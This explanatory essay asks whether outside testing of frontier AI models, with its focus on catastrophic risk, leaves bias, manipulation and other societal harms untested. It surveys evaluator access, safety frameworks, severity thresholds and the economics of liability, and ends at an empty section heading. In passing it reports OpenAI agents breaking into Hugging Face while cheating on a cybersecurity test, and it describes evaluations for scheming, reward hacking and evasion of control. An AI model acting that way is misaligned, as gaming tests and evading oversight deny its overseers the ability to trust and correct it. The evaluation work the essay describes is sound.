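# Does a focus on catastrophic risk leave the societal harms of AI models untested by outsiders?

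## What outside evaluators test and who sets the list

External evaluation is the testing of an AI model by people who do not work for its developer. They work in universities, non-profit laboratories, consultancies and government institutes. Most of the current argument concerns their work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, from companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The companies also test their own models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders should test them too, because a developer cannot foresee every risk of its own model and has a commercial interest in judging it ready.

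No evaluator can test for everything, so somebody has to choose what to test. At present, evaluators mostly test for a few severe dangers: help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act beyond human control.

### Three forms of external evaluation

The simplest way to evaluate a model from outside is to test the product that everyone can use. A researcher opens an account, asks a chatbot the same question a thousand times with one detail changed, and compares the answers. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that most evaluators had only this kind of access. But the product reaches the researcher after release, when any harm may already have begun. It also comes with safeguards, so a refusal may show only that a filter worked, not what the model could do without one. And the developer can change the system the following week.

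Cooperative evaluation is external evaluation by agreement with the developer. The evaluator usually gets privileged access, meaning access the public lacks, to a model before release, a version without safeguards, or internal records. METR, a non-profit that tests how well models can act on their own, listed what it received from OpenAI for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol: the finished model, a "railfree" version of it, the model's raw chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers), a setup guide, and answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post reporting the results.

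Such tests have tended to come late. Apollo Research writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. But OpenAI says it gave assessors of its o3 model early versions as well as launch candidates.

By auditing a company's internal records, outsiders can answer questions that they couldn't answer by prompting its model. For example, if a developer claims that its monitoring software covers every internal use of a new model, an outsider can check that only by reading logs and documents and talking to staff. Brundage and colleagues call checking a claim "verification" and measuring a property "evaluation", and the audits they propose would combine the two. They grade audits by depth on four levels. The lowest takes a few weeks and adds a limited set of internal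 documents to model access. The next takes months and includes staff interviews. The upper two are not yet feasible.

At the start of 2026 these researchers wrote that frontier auditing, in their full sense of the term, did not exist. Then OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days inside OpenAI investigating. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four outside groups to work inside the company.

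The depth of these arrangements is disputed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complains that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow access and cannot read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

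The assessments described so far examine a model or the company behind it. A use-level audit examines an AI system in one application, such as software an employer uses to sort job applicants. The same model may be used in a hiring tool, a tutoring service and a medical helpline, and auditing the hiring tool provides little information about the other two. Brundage and colleagues focus their own audits "upstream", on the developer, because an improvement there reaches every product built on the model. They add that assessments of particular deployments will still be necessary.

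### From a listed danger to a test

Testing starts with someone writing down which risks to test for. A developer does this in its safety framework, a published document in which the company names the severe risks it tests for and says what it will do if a model reaches set thresholds. Each category of danger on the list is called a risk domain. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control as a domain and defines it as risk from the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes a model's evasion of its developer's controls, and also conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Legislators can also name domains, as can governments that negotiate voluntary commitments.

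The domain is then given a threshold, a level of ability or risk at which the developer promises to add safeguards or hold the model back. For biological weapons, the threshold might be that a model gives real help to an untrained person.

To test for a risk, evaluators have to turn it into something they can measure. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how they do this. They start from a concern, for example that a non-expert could make a bioweapon. They then pick an outcome that would support the concern and a quantity that tracks the outcome. If the outcome is that the model can supply sound laboratory protocols, they can score its answers to a fixed set of biology questions. If the outcome is that the model helps someone plan an attack, they can run an uplift study, which compares how long a planning task takes people who have the model and people who don't.

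Both numbers are proxies, since nobody carries out the attack, and can mislead. CSET cites a January 2024 uplift study in which participants' own expertise affected their plans more than access to a language model did. A high score on the biology questions doesn't by itself show that a model makes an attack easier, because the same information may be available through a web search.

Last, the developer brings in outsiders to test the domain and gives them access. Matching testers to domains is routine enough that the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies on their safety practices, asked them to name each outside organisation and the risk domain it covered. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* also matches testers to domains. For OpenAI's o1 model, Apollo Research tested for scheming, in which a model covertly works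 against its developers, and METR tested autonomy and the ability to do AI research.

If a danger is not on the list, the framework has no threshold for it, and so gives the developer no reason to delay a release over a bad result or to give an unreleased model to someone who wants to test for that danger. The developer may still test for it on other grounds, and outsiders can still study it in the public product, but without the privileged access that comes with being engaged by the developer.

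### Who writes the list

Developers write the most important lists of what outsiders test, because they hold the models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about "critical safety capabilities and mitigations", which already narrows what they cover. A year later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments, which fit that definition. Apollo will ask whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would catch them. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) and monitoring in the company's largest training run of one kind. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look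 for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed.

Legislators can, at least in principle, decide what gets tested instead of leaving that choice to the developer. A government can also seek voluntary agreements with companies. TIME reported in March 2024 that the Biden administration had obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including one to test whether new models could copy themselves. METR had begun by testing for this ability.

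METR's founder, Beth Barnes, gave two reasons for its focus on autonomy. She and her colleagues were especially worried about a system that could act independently and that nobody could simply switch off, and testing for autonomy took less specialised expertise than testing for biological risk. Apollo Research has a similar speciality. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers only loss of control that arises from scheming.

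Government institutes choose in much the same way. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) said its first agenda covered significant and plausible risks for which it had staff or could find partners. Other risks would have to wait until it had built the capacity. So a topic can be missing from an evaluator's list because nobody there knew how to test for it, and its absence is weak evidence that anyone thought it unimportant.

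Funders influence what gets tested less visibly, by choosing which work to pay for. Sometimes the funder is the developer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for an evaluation, and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would bring their own funding. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on companies to admit several evaluation organisations across a range of priority risk areas, though someone would still have to decide which areas have priority.

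### Catastrophic risk and societal harms

Frameworks and laws on severe danger usually set a severity floor, the smallest harm they cover. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm above a very high floor, often stated in deaths or dollars, though the figure varies between documents. An example would be a criminal gang using a model to break into hospital computers across a whole country, so that ambulances are turned away and many patients die.

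Societal harms are bias, manipulation of users, and harms to work, privacy and public information, some of which are already occurring. The AI Safety Institute gave an everyday example in an early demonstration. Its researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model play a friend recommending a career. When told that a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested a career in diplomacy in 93% of its answers and one as a historian in 4%. If the parents were less affluent, diplomacy fell to 13% and historian rose to 74%.

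The institute presented this as a demonstration and did not claim it was robust research, and no real teenager acted on the advice. Still, it illustrates the difference in scale. If the advice did harm, the result would be lower salaries across many households, with no single deadly event. A severity floor excludes such harm however many households it affects, unless the drafters let small harms add up.

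Some harms belong to both groups, and manipulation is the clearest example. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, lists human persuasion among the abilities that could help malicious actors, alongside cybercrime and weapons. A few lines later, it lists manipulation and persuasion among societal impacts, alongside privacy and discrimination. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure that scores it. Here manipulation counts as a sign that a model is not behaving as its developer intended. An evaluator could do that work well and still learn little about whether a chatbot plays on its users' loneliness, so readers can't tell which harm the tests address just from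 seeing "manipulation" on a list.

### How the present list arose

The first government body for testing frontier models started with a much wider remit than the present list of tests suggests. On 26 October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, announced an AI Safety Institute that would cover risks from bias, misinformation and other social harms to the gravest dangers AI might pose. He argued that the only people then testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and that they should not assess their own work.

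Researchers already disagreed about which of those risks deserved priority. Sunak quoted a statement, made that year by hundreds of AI experts, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He conceded in the same speech that some experts thought humanity would never lose control of AI. He also asked how anyone could write laws for something not yet fully understood. In comments published by the University of Oxford (2023) that day, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected that this question ignored a large body of research that had identified AI's greatest social and ethical risks and worked on reducing them.

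The new institute tried to cover both catastrophic risk and societal harms. Its founding paper set four priorities for evaluation: abilities useful to malicious actors, societal impacts, the security of the systems, and loss of control. By February 2024, Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, was leading its work on societal impacts. A year later the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias, as LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* (2025) reported.

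AI ethics scholars and civil-society groups argue that the focus on catastrophic risk leaves bias, manipulation, and harm to work and public information without independent testing, even though people already experience these harms. Others respond that discrimination law, consumer protection, platform rules, and audits of how models are used address such harms better than tests of a model can. A third group wants a single audit to cover both catastrophic risks and societal harms.

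## The case that a focus on catastrophe leaves present harms untested

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied within days. Their 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was a widely read account of the harms of large language models. They thought the letter focused on hypothetical future machines and left out how companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data, spreading synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted regulation that would force the companies to be open about what they had built.

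Earlier critics wrote mainly about where regulators should look and said little about testing. Since then, companies have published safety frameworks and governments have set up testing institutes, so later critics have been more specific. They object to how the frameworks define serious harm, who gets access to unreleased models, who makes those decisions, and the reliance on laboratory tests.

### What a severity floor excludes

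Recent New York legislation on large AI models covers only harms involving more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing. *Testimony* (2026), a written submission to a state senate hearing that January, accepts that the law should deal with disasters of that size. But it argues that defining high risk around them leaves out harms that people suffer now, and that those harms fall disproportionately on marginalised and working-class New Yorkers.

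Suppose landlords across the state use a tenant-screening tool built on a large model, and it wrongly rejects 50,000 people a year, costing each of them $2,000 in extra rent and fees. The yearly loss is $100 million, a tenth of the $1 billion floor, and there are no deaths. Even after ten years, the loss would count only if a court treated half a million separate refusals as one incident.

The companies' own thresholds have been higher. The first version of Anthropic's safety framework defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, "directly caused" by an AI model. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) objected to both the causal requirement and the numbers. AI-written misinformation might gradually destroy trust in democratic institutions without any one model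 being the direct cause. Several models might also exceed the threshold together while each stays under it. She also asked how the figures were chosen, since a developer that wanted to avoid strict rules would have a reason to argue for higher ones.

Anthropic has since replaced that version, but Kasirzadeh's argument is still useful because it doesn't depend on caring more about bias than about catastrophe. She wants companies to prevent catastrophes, and thinks a narrow definition will make them miss some. She is less sure what should replace it. Writing a wider definition that somebody could test against is harder than showing that a definition is too narrow. One of her suggestions is a system that would simulate long chains of causes, but she concedes that predicting indirect effects far ahead would be enormously complex.

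### Which domains the companies list

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. Nine of the 12 companies monitor two to four risk domains. The domains that recur are cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only Google DeepMind covers all four.

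SaferAI thinks a framework should cover those same four domains, so it did not mark companies down for leaving out discrimination. It did grade them on whether they explained what they left out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped to write, scored above 10%.

OpenAI and Meta publish conditions for putting a risk on the list. As Stelling and colleagues summarise them, the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Bias in hiring is plausible, and researchers can measure at least some of it. But employers discriminated long before they had AI, so a company could say that the risk isn't new. The bias also builds up over years, and a court can award compensation, so it is arguably neither instantaneous nor irremediable. Hiring bias could therefore fail two of the conditions however many people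 it affected.

Developers can also leave severe dangers off their lists of risks because those dangers are hard to measure. Cohere, a Canadian developer, leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and models that copy themselves, saying that research into whether they would lead to real harm is still immature.

One of the 12 frameworks does name discrimination. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out the approach of NVIDIA, the chip maker, and list "at-scale discrimination" as one of four hazards that a frontier model may present, beside cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, and persuasion and manipulation. They also have a different way of ranking hazards. NVIDIA gives each hazard a score between 1 and 64:

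Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The formula has no term for deaths or financial losses, so a harm can score highly without killing anyone. A hazard gets more points if it is permanent or comes from a fault that is hard to detect, and discrimination by software can meet both conditions. But slow harms score lower, because instantaneous onset is worth 2 and gradual onset 0.5. If every other term is at its maximum, a sudden hazard scores 64 and a gradual one scores 40.

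NVIDIA's example shows that a developer can cover discrimination and bioweapons in the same document. It shows much less about testing, because NVIDIA also said there that it was not then developing frontier models. NVIDIA's own teams were mainly responsible for the assessment, with a committee to approve the riskiest products.

### Maynard's "orphan risks"

In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (The Future of Being Human, 2026), Andrew Maynard, who studies how institutions deal with risk, offers an explanation of why some harms drop off these lists. He uses "orphan risk" to mean a risk that matters to society but that the companies' safety work is not organised to address.

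Maynard compared documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Some were safety frameworks and others were compliance documents, in which a company responds to legal requirements. Maynard uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and the risks regulators select for it.

Companies covered weapons and other acute, quantifiable dangers both in their own frameworks and in the documents they wrote to comply with the law. They discussed harmful manipulation where the law required it, but most of their own frameworks left it out. OpenAI, for example, dropped persuasion from its own framework in 2025, then covered harmful manipulation a year later in a document written to meet Californian and European law. Maynard saw little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown during that year, and concluded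 that regulators had begun to influence which dangers companies list.

He identifies four filters that a risk usually has to pass before a company will include it in its own framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. A companion chatbot might encourage lonely people to keep talking to it, for example. Its maker would struggle to measure where ordinary enjoyment becomes harmful attachment, and an auditor would struggle to check the measurement. One user's loneliness falls far below a severity threshold of thousands of deaths. If the maker fixed the problem, people might spend less time with its product and more with a competitor's.

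Only one of the four filters, severity, has much to do with a focus on catastrophe. A company that dropped its severity floor could still leave the chatbot's effect on lonely people off its list, because it couldn't measure the effect or because fixing it would cost too much. So Maynard's paper supports the view that companies neglect such harms, but casts some doubt on whether worry about catastrophe is the main reason.

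The safety differential measures how far a company and its regulators disagree. The gap could be wide because the regulators asked for too much, so showing that the company was wrong would require separate evidence of the harm.

Maynard's paper is a preprint. He says he spent two days working on a draft with Fable 5, an Anthropic model, found it below his standard, and then rewrote it alone over three days until every part matched his own thinking. Anthropic is also one of the four companies whose documents he compares, but those documents are public and dated, so other researchers can check his comparison against them.

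### Who gets inside

Leaving a harm off the list matters more for outsiders than for the developer, who can test its own model for anything. The British government's testing institute, for example, is an outside body that dropped its work on bias in 2025. LBC's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* (2025) reported fears that the government was turning from safety towards national security.

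The institute's new remit was narrower, but it wasn't confined to catastrophes. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee chair that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. People suffer those crimes every day, mostly one victim at a time. Ministers seem to have kept them in the remit because they are matters of crime and security, while bias is not usually treated as either. A focus on catastrophe alone would not explain why the institute lost its bias work but kept fraud in its remit.

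Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, apply this argument to civil society's access. Before releasing its Mythos model, Anthropic became worried about what the model could do to computer systems, so it brought in 12 technology and finance companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and 40 other organisations to prepare a response. Scorah and Petras found no AI accountability group or trade union among those consulted. They argue that the abilities that threaten infrastructure could also damage elections and people's livelihoods, and that nobody consulted had the job of considering those harms.

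They anticipate the objection that a cybersecurity problem calls for cybersecurity experts, and reply that a cyberattack on this scale would have social and democratic consequences, which accountability groups exist to study. That is a good reason to invite such groups to plan a response. It is weaker evidence that societal harms go untested, because Anthropic had gathered these companies to find and repair software flaws, and being left out of that work is different from being refused access to test the model for bias.

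Scorah and Petras also put some of the blame on their own side, the accountability field, which they describe as new, fragmented and short of money. If they are right, a developer that offered privileged access for testing societal harms might have trouble finding enough organisations ready to use it.

### Who decides which harms are serious

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers and the safety organisations close to them have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. They base their argument on the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later developed some of the first formal methods of risk analysis for nuclear power.

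Starr gave engineers the job of estimating how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do, and left society, through its representatives and regulators, to decide how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk people already accept in ordinary life. A regulator could dispute that limit, and an engineer could try to show that a reactor stayed below it.

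AI companies' safety frameworks, in contrast, include promises that a model will not cause, for example, "large-scale catastrophe". Khlaaf and Myers West complain that the companies neither define such terms nor attach probabilities to them, and that no public body agreed to the level of risk these promises imply. SaferAI, whose researchers take catastrophic risk from AI very seriously, found a similar weakness. All 12 companies in its study scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would tolerate.

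Starr also distinguished societal risk, the chance of one event that kills many people, from individual risk, the chance that any given person will be harmed. Khlaaf and Myers West report him as saying that autocracies and military organisations rely heavily on societal risk, while democracies use a mixture of both. A threshold of thousands of deaths counts only the large event. If a medical chatbot's bad advice killed two patients a month in different hospitals, the deaths would never reach that threshold, though the chatbot might greatly raise the risk for anyone who relied on it.

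Counting by individual risk would still give little weight to some harms that critics care about, because harms spread thinly over many people count for little under either method. Starr's individual scale treats one person disabled for a year as worse than 365 people each disabled for a day. On that scale, a family that a screening tool keeps out of decent housing for years would count for a lot, but a slight worsening of the news that everyone reads would count for little because it harms each person so slightly.

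Others share the AI Now Institute's objection about who decides. Kasirzadeh calls the choice of a death threshold a question of authority and power in defining the value of human life. Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, published *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* in May 2026, after the Trump administration announced that it intended to test frontier models before release. The statement criticised the make-up of a proposed working group, which would reportedly consist of government and industry, with no independent researchers, unions, consumer advocates, state regulators or members of the communities that AI systems affect.

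A related worry is that evaluators may depend too much on the companies they evaluate. When the British institute changed its name, Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, welcomed the possibility that it might examine military uses of AI but said that this work must be insulated from partnerships with industry. Otherwise, she warned, evaluators could approve unready systems after superficial checks. Her statement focused on defence and did not mention the loss of the institute's work on bias.

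This doesn't settle which harms should come first, since an open and democratic process might put bioweapons at the top and bias at the bottom. An elected legislature set New York's floor of 100 deaths, and the critics in the senate hearing still thought it was wrong. So anyone who objects that a severity floor leaves out present harms needs an argument about the harms themselves, whoever set the floor.

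### What a laboratory test can miss

Before an airliner can carry passengers, regulators certify its design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, not against a general test for vehicles. Khlaaf and Myers West use this comparison to argue that an AI model cannot be safe or unsafe in the abstract. A traditional safety case, the structured argument an engineer makes to get a system approved, covers one application in one defined setting. A model's score on a set of puzzles is very weak evidence of how it will perform when a soldier uses it to choose targets.

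NVIDIA's framework also rates risk by use, so software that recognises objects is low-risk when a shop uses it to count stock and higher-risk when a hospital uses it to detect surgical instruments. NVIDIA will lower a model's risk category if engineers test it under defined conditions and then technically restrict it to those conditions. Simkin and colleagues say much of the difficulty of assessing frontier models arises because nobody has specified where people will use them.

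*Testimony* proposes to build this into law by defining high-risk AI according to its intended use and audience instead of the model's complexity or cost. Under that definition, a small, cheap program that decides who gets an apartment could face stricter rules than a huge model that suggests recipes. Data & Society wants oversight along the whole chain of development and deployment, and objects to relying on one laboratory test of the few models that officials call "frontier". Its statement quotes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that would run the tests, which had recently called monitoring after release crucial.

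This objection is in tension with the complaint about access. If a harm appears only once a hospital or an employer uses a model, an evaluator who gets the model a month before release won't find it, however good the access. A stronger case for testing models in use therefore implies that outsiders lose less when they are denied access before release.

Critics can hold both positions, but only about different harms. A tendency to give poorer teenagers less ambitious career advice is a property of the model, so evaluators can test for it before anyone uses the product. Whether that advice influences pupils depends on how their school's careers service uses it. Early access would help evaluators find the tendency, but it would do almost nothing to help them assess its influence on pupils.

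### A weak claim and a strong claim

Some of these critics claim only that outsiders with privileged access test less for societal harms than for catastrophic risks. Others make the stronger claim that the focus on catastrophe causes this neglect by drawing attention, money or rules away from present harms.

The statement from Data & Society, the New York testimony and the article by Scorah and Petras need only the weak claim. All three call for testing to cover other harms and include other people, but none asks anyone to stop preparing for disasters. *Testimony* says that the law must regulate crisis scenarios, and Scorah and Petras call Anthropic's warning about Mythos laudable.

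SaferAI's study supports the weak claim, since discrimination is missing from the domains that recur across the 12 frameworks. But the study can't prove the claim alone, because Stelling and colleagues looked only at what companies commit to in their frameworks. They point out that a company may do more or less in practice than it has written down. For example, a developer could hire outsiders to test for bias without having promised to.

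Maynard goes further, saying that manipulation is excluded because of how companies define risk. He does not say that fear of catastrophe has taken anything away from work on other harms.

Gebru and her co-authors wrote in 2023 that talk of powerful digital minds was steering the debate away from actual harms. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues something similar in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). "Once again we're talking about existential risk," she says, while other dangers that exist today lose priority. She also thinks Silicon Valley is more comfortable with this subject than with surveillance or the environmental impact of data centres. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers use speculative existential risks, together with the idea of an arms race with China, to justify weaker safety standards for military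 systems.

Shoker's main example is also military. She points to AI systems that armed forces already use to kill people. This harm is present and very severe, so it doesn't fit neatly into a contrast between rare disasters and everyday unfairness. If Shoker, Khlaaf and Myers West are right, the focus on speculative catastrophe has weakened scrutiny of deadly weapons. It would take a further argument to show that this focus has also reduced testing of chatbots for bias.

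That argument holds only if companies and governments would have given outsiders more access to test for societal harms had they worried less about catastrophe. The lack of testing may have other causes. Societal harms may be hard to measure, companies may lose customers by fixing them, and the organisations that would test for them are short of money. Judging by the British institute's list, a government may also prefer its testers to work on crime and security.

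AI as Normal Technology's October 2026 essay *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* offers a less suspicious version of the strong claim. It raises the possibility that warnings of human extinction are sincere but mistaken, and counterproductive for AI safety. But it also grants that the people who give these warnings are right on an important point, that governments spend far too little on preparing for catastrophes of any kind. Since the 2009 flu pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels have recommended ways to prepare for the next one, and governments never carried out most of the recommendations. This makes it harder to argue that preparing for catastrophe took money needed for work on present harms, though the warnings could still have taken up the attention of officials and journalists.

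## The case for leaving these harms to other regimes

In the spring and summer of 2023, months before any AI company published a safety framework, two groups of researchers published papers explaining why the most capable models needed tests for severe dangers. Neither paper argues that societal harms matter less.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that researchers were already testing models for gender and racial bias, toxic language and truthfulness. Very few tests were aimed at harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, so the paper's 21 authors, several of them at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed "extending this toolbox". They left two kinds of risk out of scope, though they called both "important". The first was the risk of a model doing an important job badly, which they thought existing tests could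 handle. The second was structural risk, which depends on how AI interacts with wider social, political and economic forces. They thought testing a model would reveal less about this kind of risk.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) says governments should deal urgently with the risks of current systems, and presents rules for frontier models as one part of a wider set of policies.

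The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, comes closer to ranking harms. In a report on its members' safety frameworks, it separates manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions, as the nuclear, financial and national security sectors do. It argues that this lets a company spend its resources in proportion to how likely and how severe the risks are. It still calls the remaining risks "important AI concerns", and says that many developers have broader policies for managing them. Those policies are internal, so they don't answer the complaint that outsiders are not testing for these risks.

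None of these documents makes all five arguments below, but together with the economics of accident law, they supply most of a serious reply to the critics.

### Harms that courts can repair

A court can order a refund if a lender's software overcharges a customer, but it can't undo an epidemic. Anderljung and colleagues build this difference into their definition of a frontier model. They want to regulate the development only of models that could do such serious harm that "ex post remedies will be insufficient", meaning remedies after the event.

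Steven Shavell, who studies the economics of law at Harvard, had worked out the general conditions for this kind of reasoning decades earlier. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983), published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984, compared two ways of controlling accidents. Courts can make injurers pay for harm they have done (liability), or an authority can set rules in advance (safety regulation). He thought the choice depended on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

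He gives the mathematics in a later encyclopedia entry, Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*. A firm spends an amount x on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society wants the firm to choose the x that makes this total as small as possible:

Total cost = x + p(x)h

If the firm must always pay for the harm, its expected costs equal the total cost to society. It will therefore choose the level of care that is best for society as a whole, without needing an inspector to tell it what that level is.

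Liability gives a firm too little reason to prevent harm when the firm could not pay the damages. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and its model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, so a safeguard that costs $2 billion and removes the risk is worth buying. But the developer can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, and it saves money by skipping the safeguard. A threat of larger damages wouldn't help, since the developer couldn't pay even the $500 billion. A rule imposed in advance could make it buy the safeguard.

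The firm also takes too little care if it expects to escape liability, for example because nobody can trace the pollution back to its factory. In this case, courts can correct the incentive by raising damages from h, the harm done, to h/q, where q is the probability that the firm is held liable. A firm held liable for one accident in ten would then pay ten times the harm, so its expected payment per accident would equal the harm.

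Where these problems are absent, liability has advantages over regulation. Victims often know how they were hurt, while a regulator may know little about the risk. Shavell (2012) also showed in a simple model that enforcing a negligence rule costs less than enforcing regulation, because a court examines a firm's conduct only if harm occurs. Shavell was not writing about AI, but his analysis fits the division of work well, since a rich company can compensate the customers of a biased product but could not compensate the victims of a pandemic.

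Only one of Shavell's two reasons for regulating in advance, the injurer's inability to pay, is special to catastrophes. The other, the chance of escaping suit, may be greater for societal harms. Take again the tenant-screening tool that costs each of 50,000 people $2,000 a year. If a lawsuit costs $5,000, no tenant has a reason to sue alone. Shavell describes a similar case in which care costing a hundredth of the harm would prevent it entirely, but the loss is smaller than the cost of suing, so nobody sues and the injurer takes no care. At the same ratio, the landlords' software supplier would decline to spend $1 million to prevent $100 million of harm to tenants.

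The tenants could perhaps pool their claims, or a court could multiply the damages, but someone still has to notice the wrong. Each tenant sees one refusal, and the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands. Shavell recommends liability where victims naturally observe how harm comes about, and thinks regulation may do better where the state must make an effort to find out. By his analysis, liability therefore suits some societal harms better than others. A patient injured by a chatbot's bad advice may have the conversation saved on a phone, which makes a lawsuit at least possible, but someone whom a biased program has ranked slightly lower probably has no evidence to show a lawyer.

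Courts also need evidence, because under a negligence rule a judge has to work out how much care was reasonable and how much the firm took. Test results would help with both, so a lack of testing before release weakens the remedy afterwards. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally an advantage.

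Some societal harms may also be hard to reverse. Shevlane and colleagues include "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse" among their examples of extreme harm, alongside war between states. By that standard, damage to public information could count as a catastrophe.

### Harms that depend on the user

Nobody can tell from a model alone whether its use of a person's sex is discrimination, because that depends on the application. The same model could help a clinic read blood tests, where taking account of a patient's sex is ordinary medicine, and help a lender set interest rates, where taking account of a customer's sex would break the law in many countries.

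Anderljung and colleagues note that the context which makes an output harmful may not be visible to a developer while building the model. In their examples, a model that writes good promotional copy is useful to a company but harmful when a propagandist uses it, and editing someone's photograph may be art if the person agreed to it and harassment if not.

For bias, this suggests auditing the deployer, the organisation that uses the model. The deployer knows who applied, what the software recommended and what its staff did next, and it can change the procedure if the results are unfair. It is also easy to find, since a bank, for example, has an address and a regulator. A person who wants help making a virus is much harder to identify, so the developer may be the last party the law can reach before the harm. Anderljung and colleagues argue similarly that rules for particular sectors would miss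 some severe risks, because criminals, terrorists and hostile states are harder to regulate than the companies in those sectors. This reasoning explains why weapons tests should take place at the developer and bias audits at the deployer, without assuming that bias matters less.

But many people use these models directly. When a teenager asks a public chatbot what career to choose, the developer is also the deployer, so there is no school or employer to audit.

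Even where a separate deployer exists, it may be a small firm that bought access to a model it can't inspect. If 10,000 letting agents use the same biased model, each would need its own audit to find the same fault, and none could correct it in the model. Anderljung and colleagues hope that dealing with problems upstream will make it easier for smaller companies to build products with confidence. They were discussing severe dangers, but an upstream test for bias would help letting agents similarly.

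Context matters for weapons as well. The same researchers say a capability should count as dangerous only if access to it significantly raises the risk of harm above what it would be without the model. A model that repeats instructions for a weapon adds little risk if they are already easy to find. Evaluators can't tell how much risk a model adds by looking at the model alone, but they still test models for such knowledge and treat the results as partial evidence. They could treat the results of a bias test the same way.

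### Regulators that already exist

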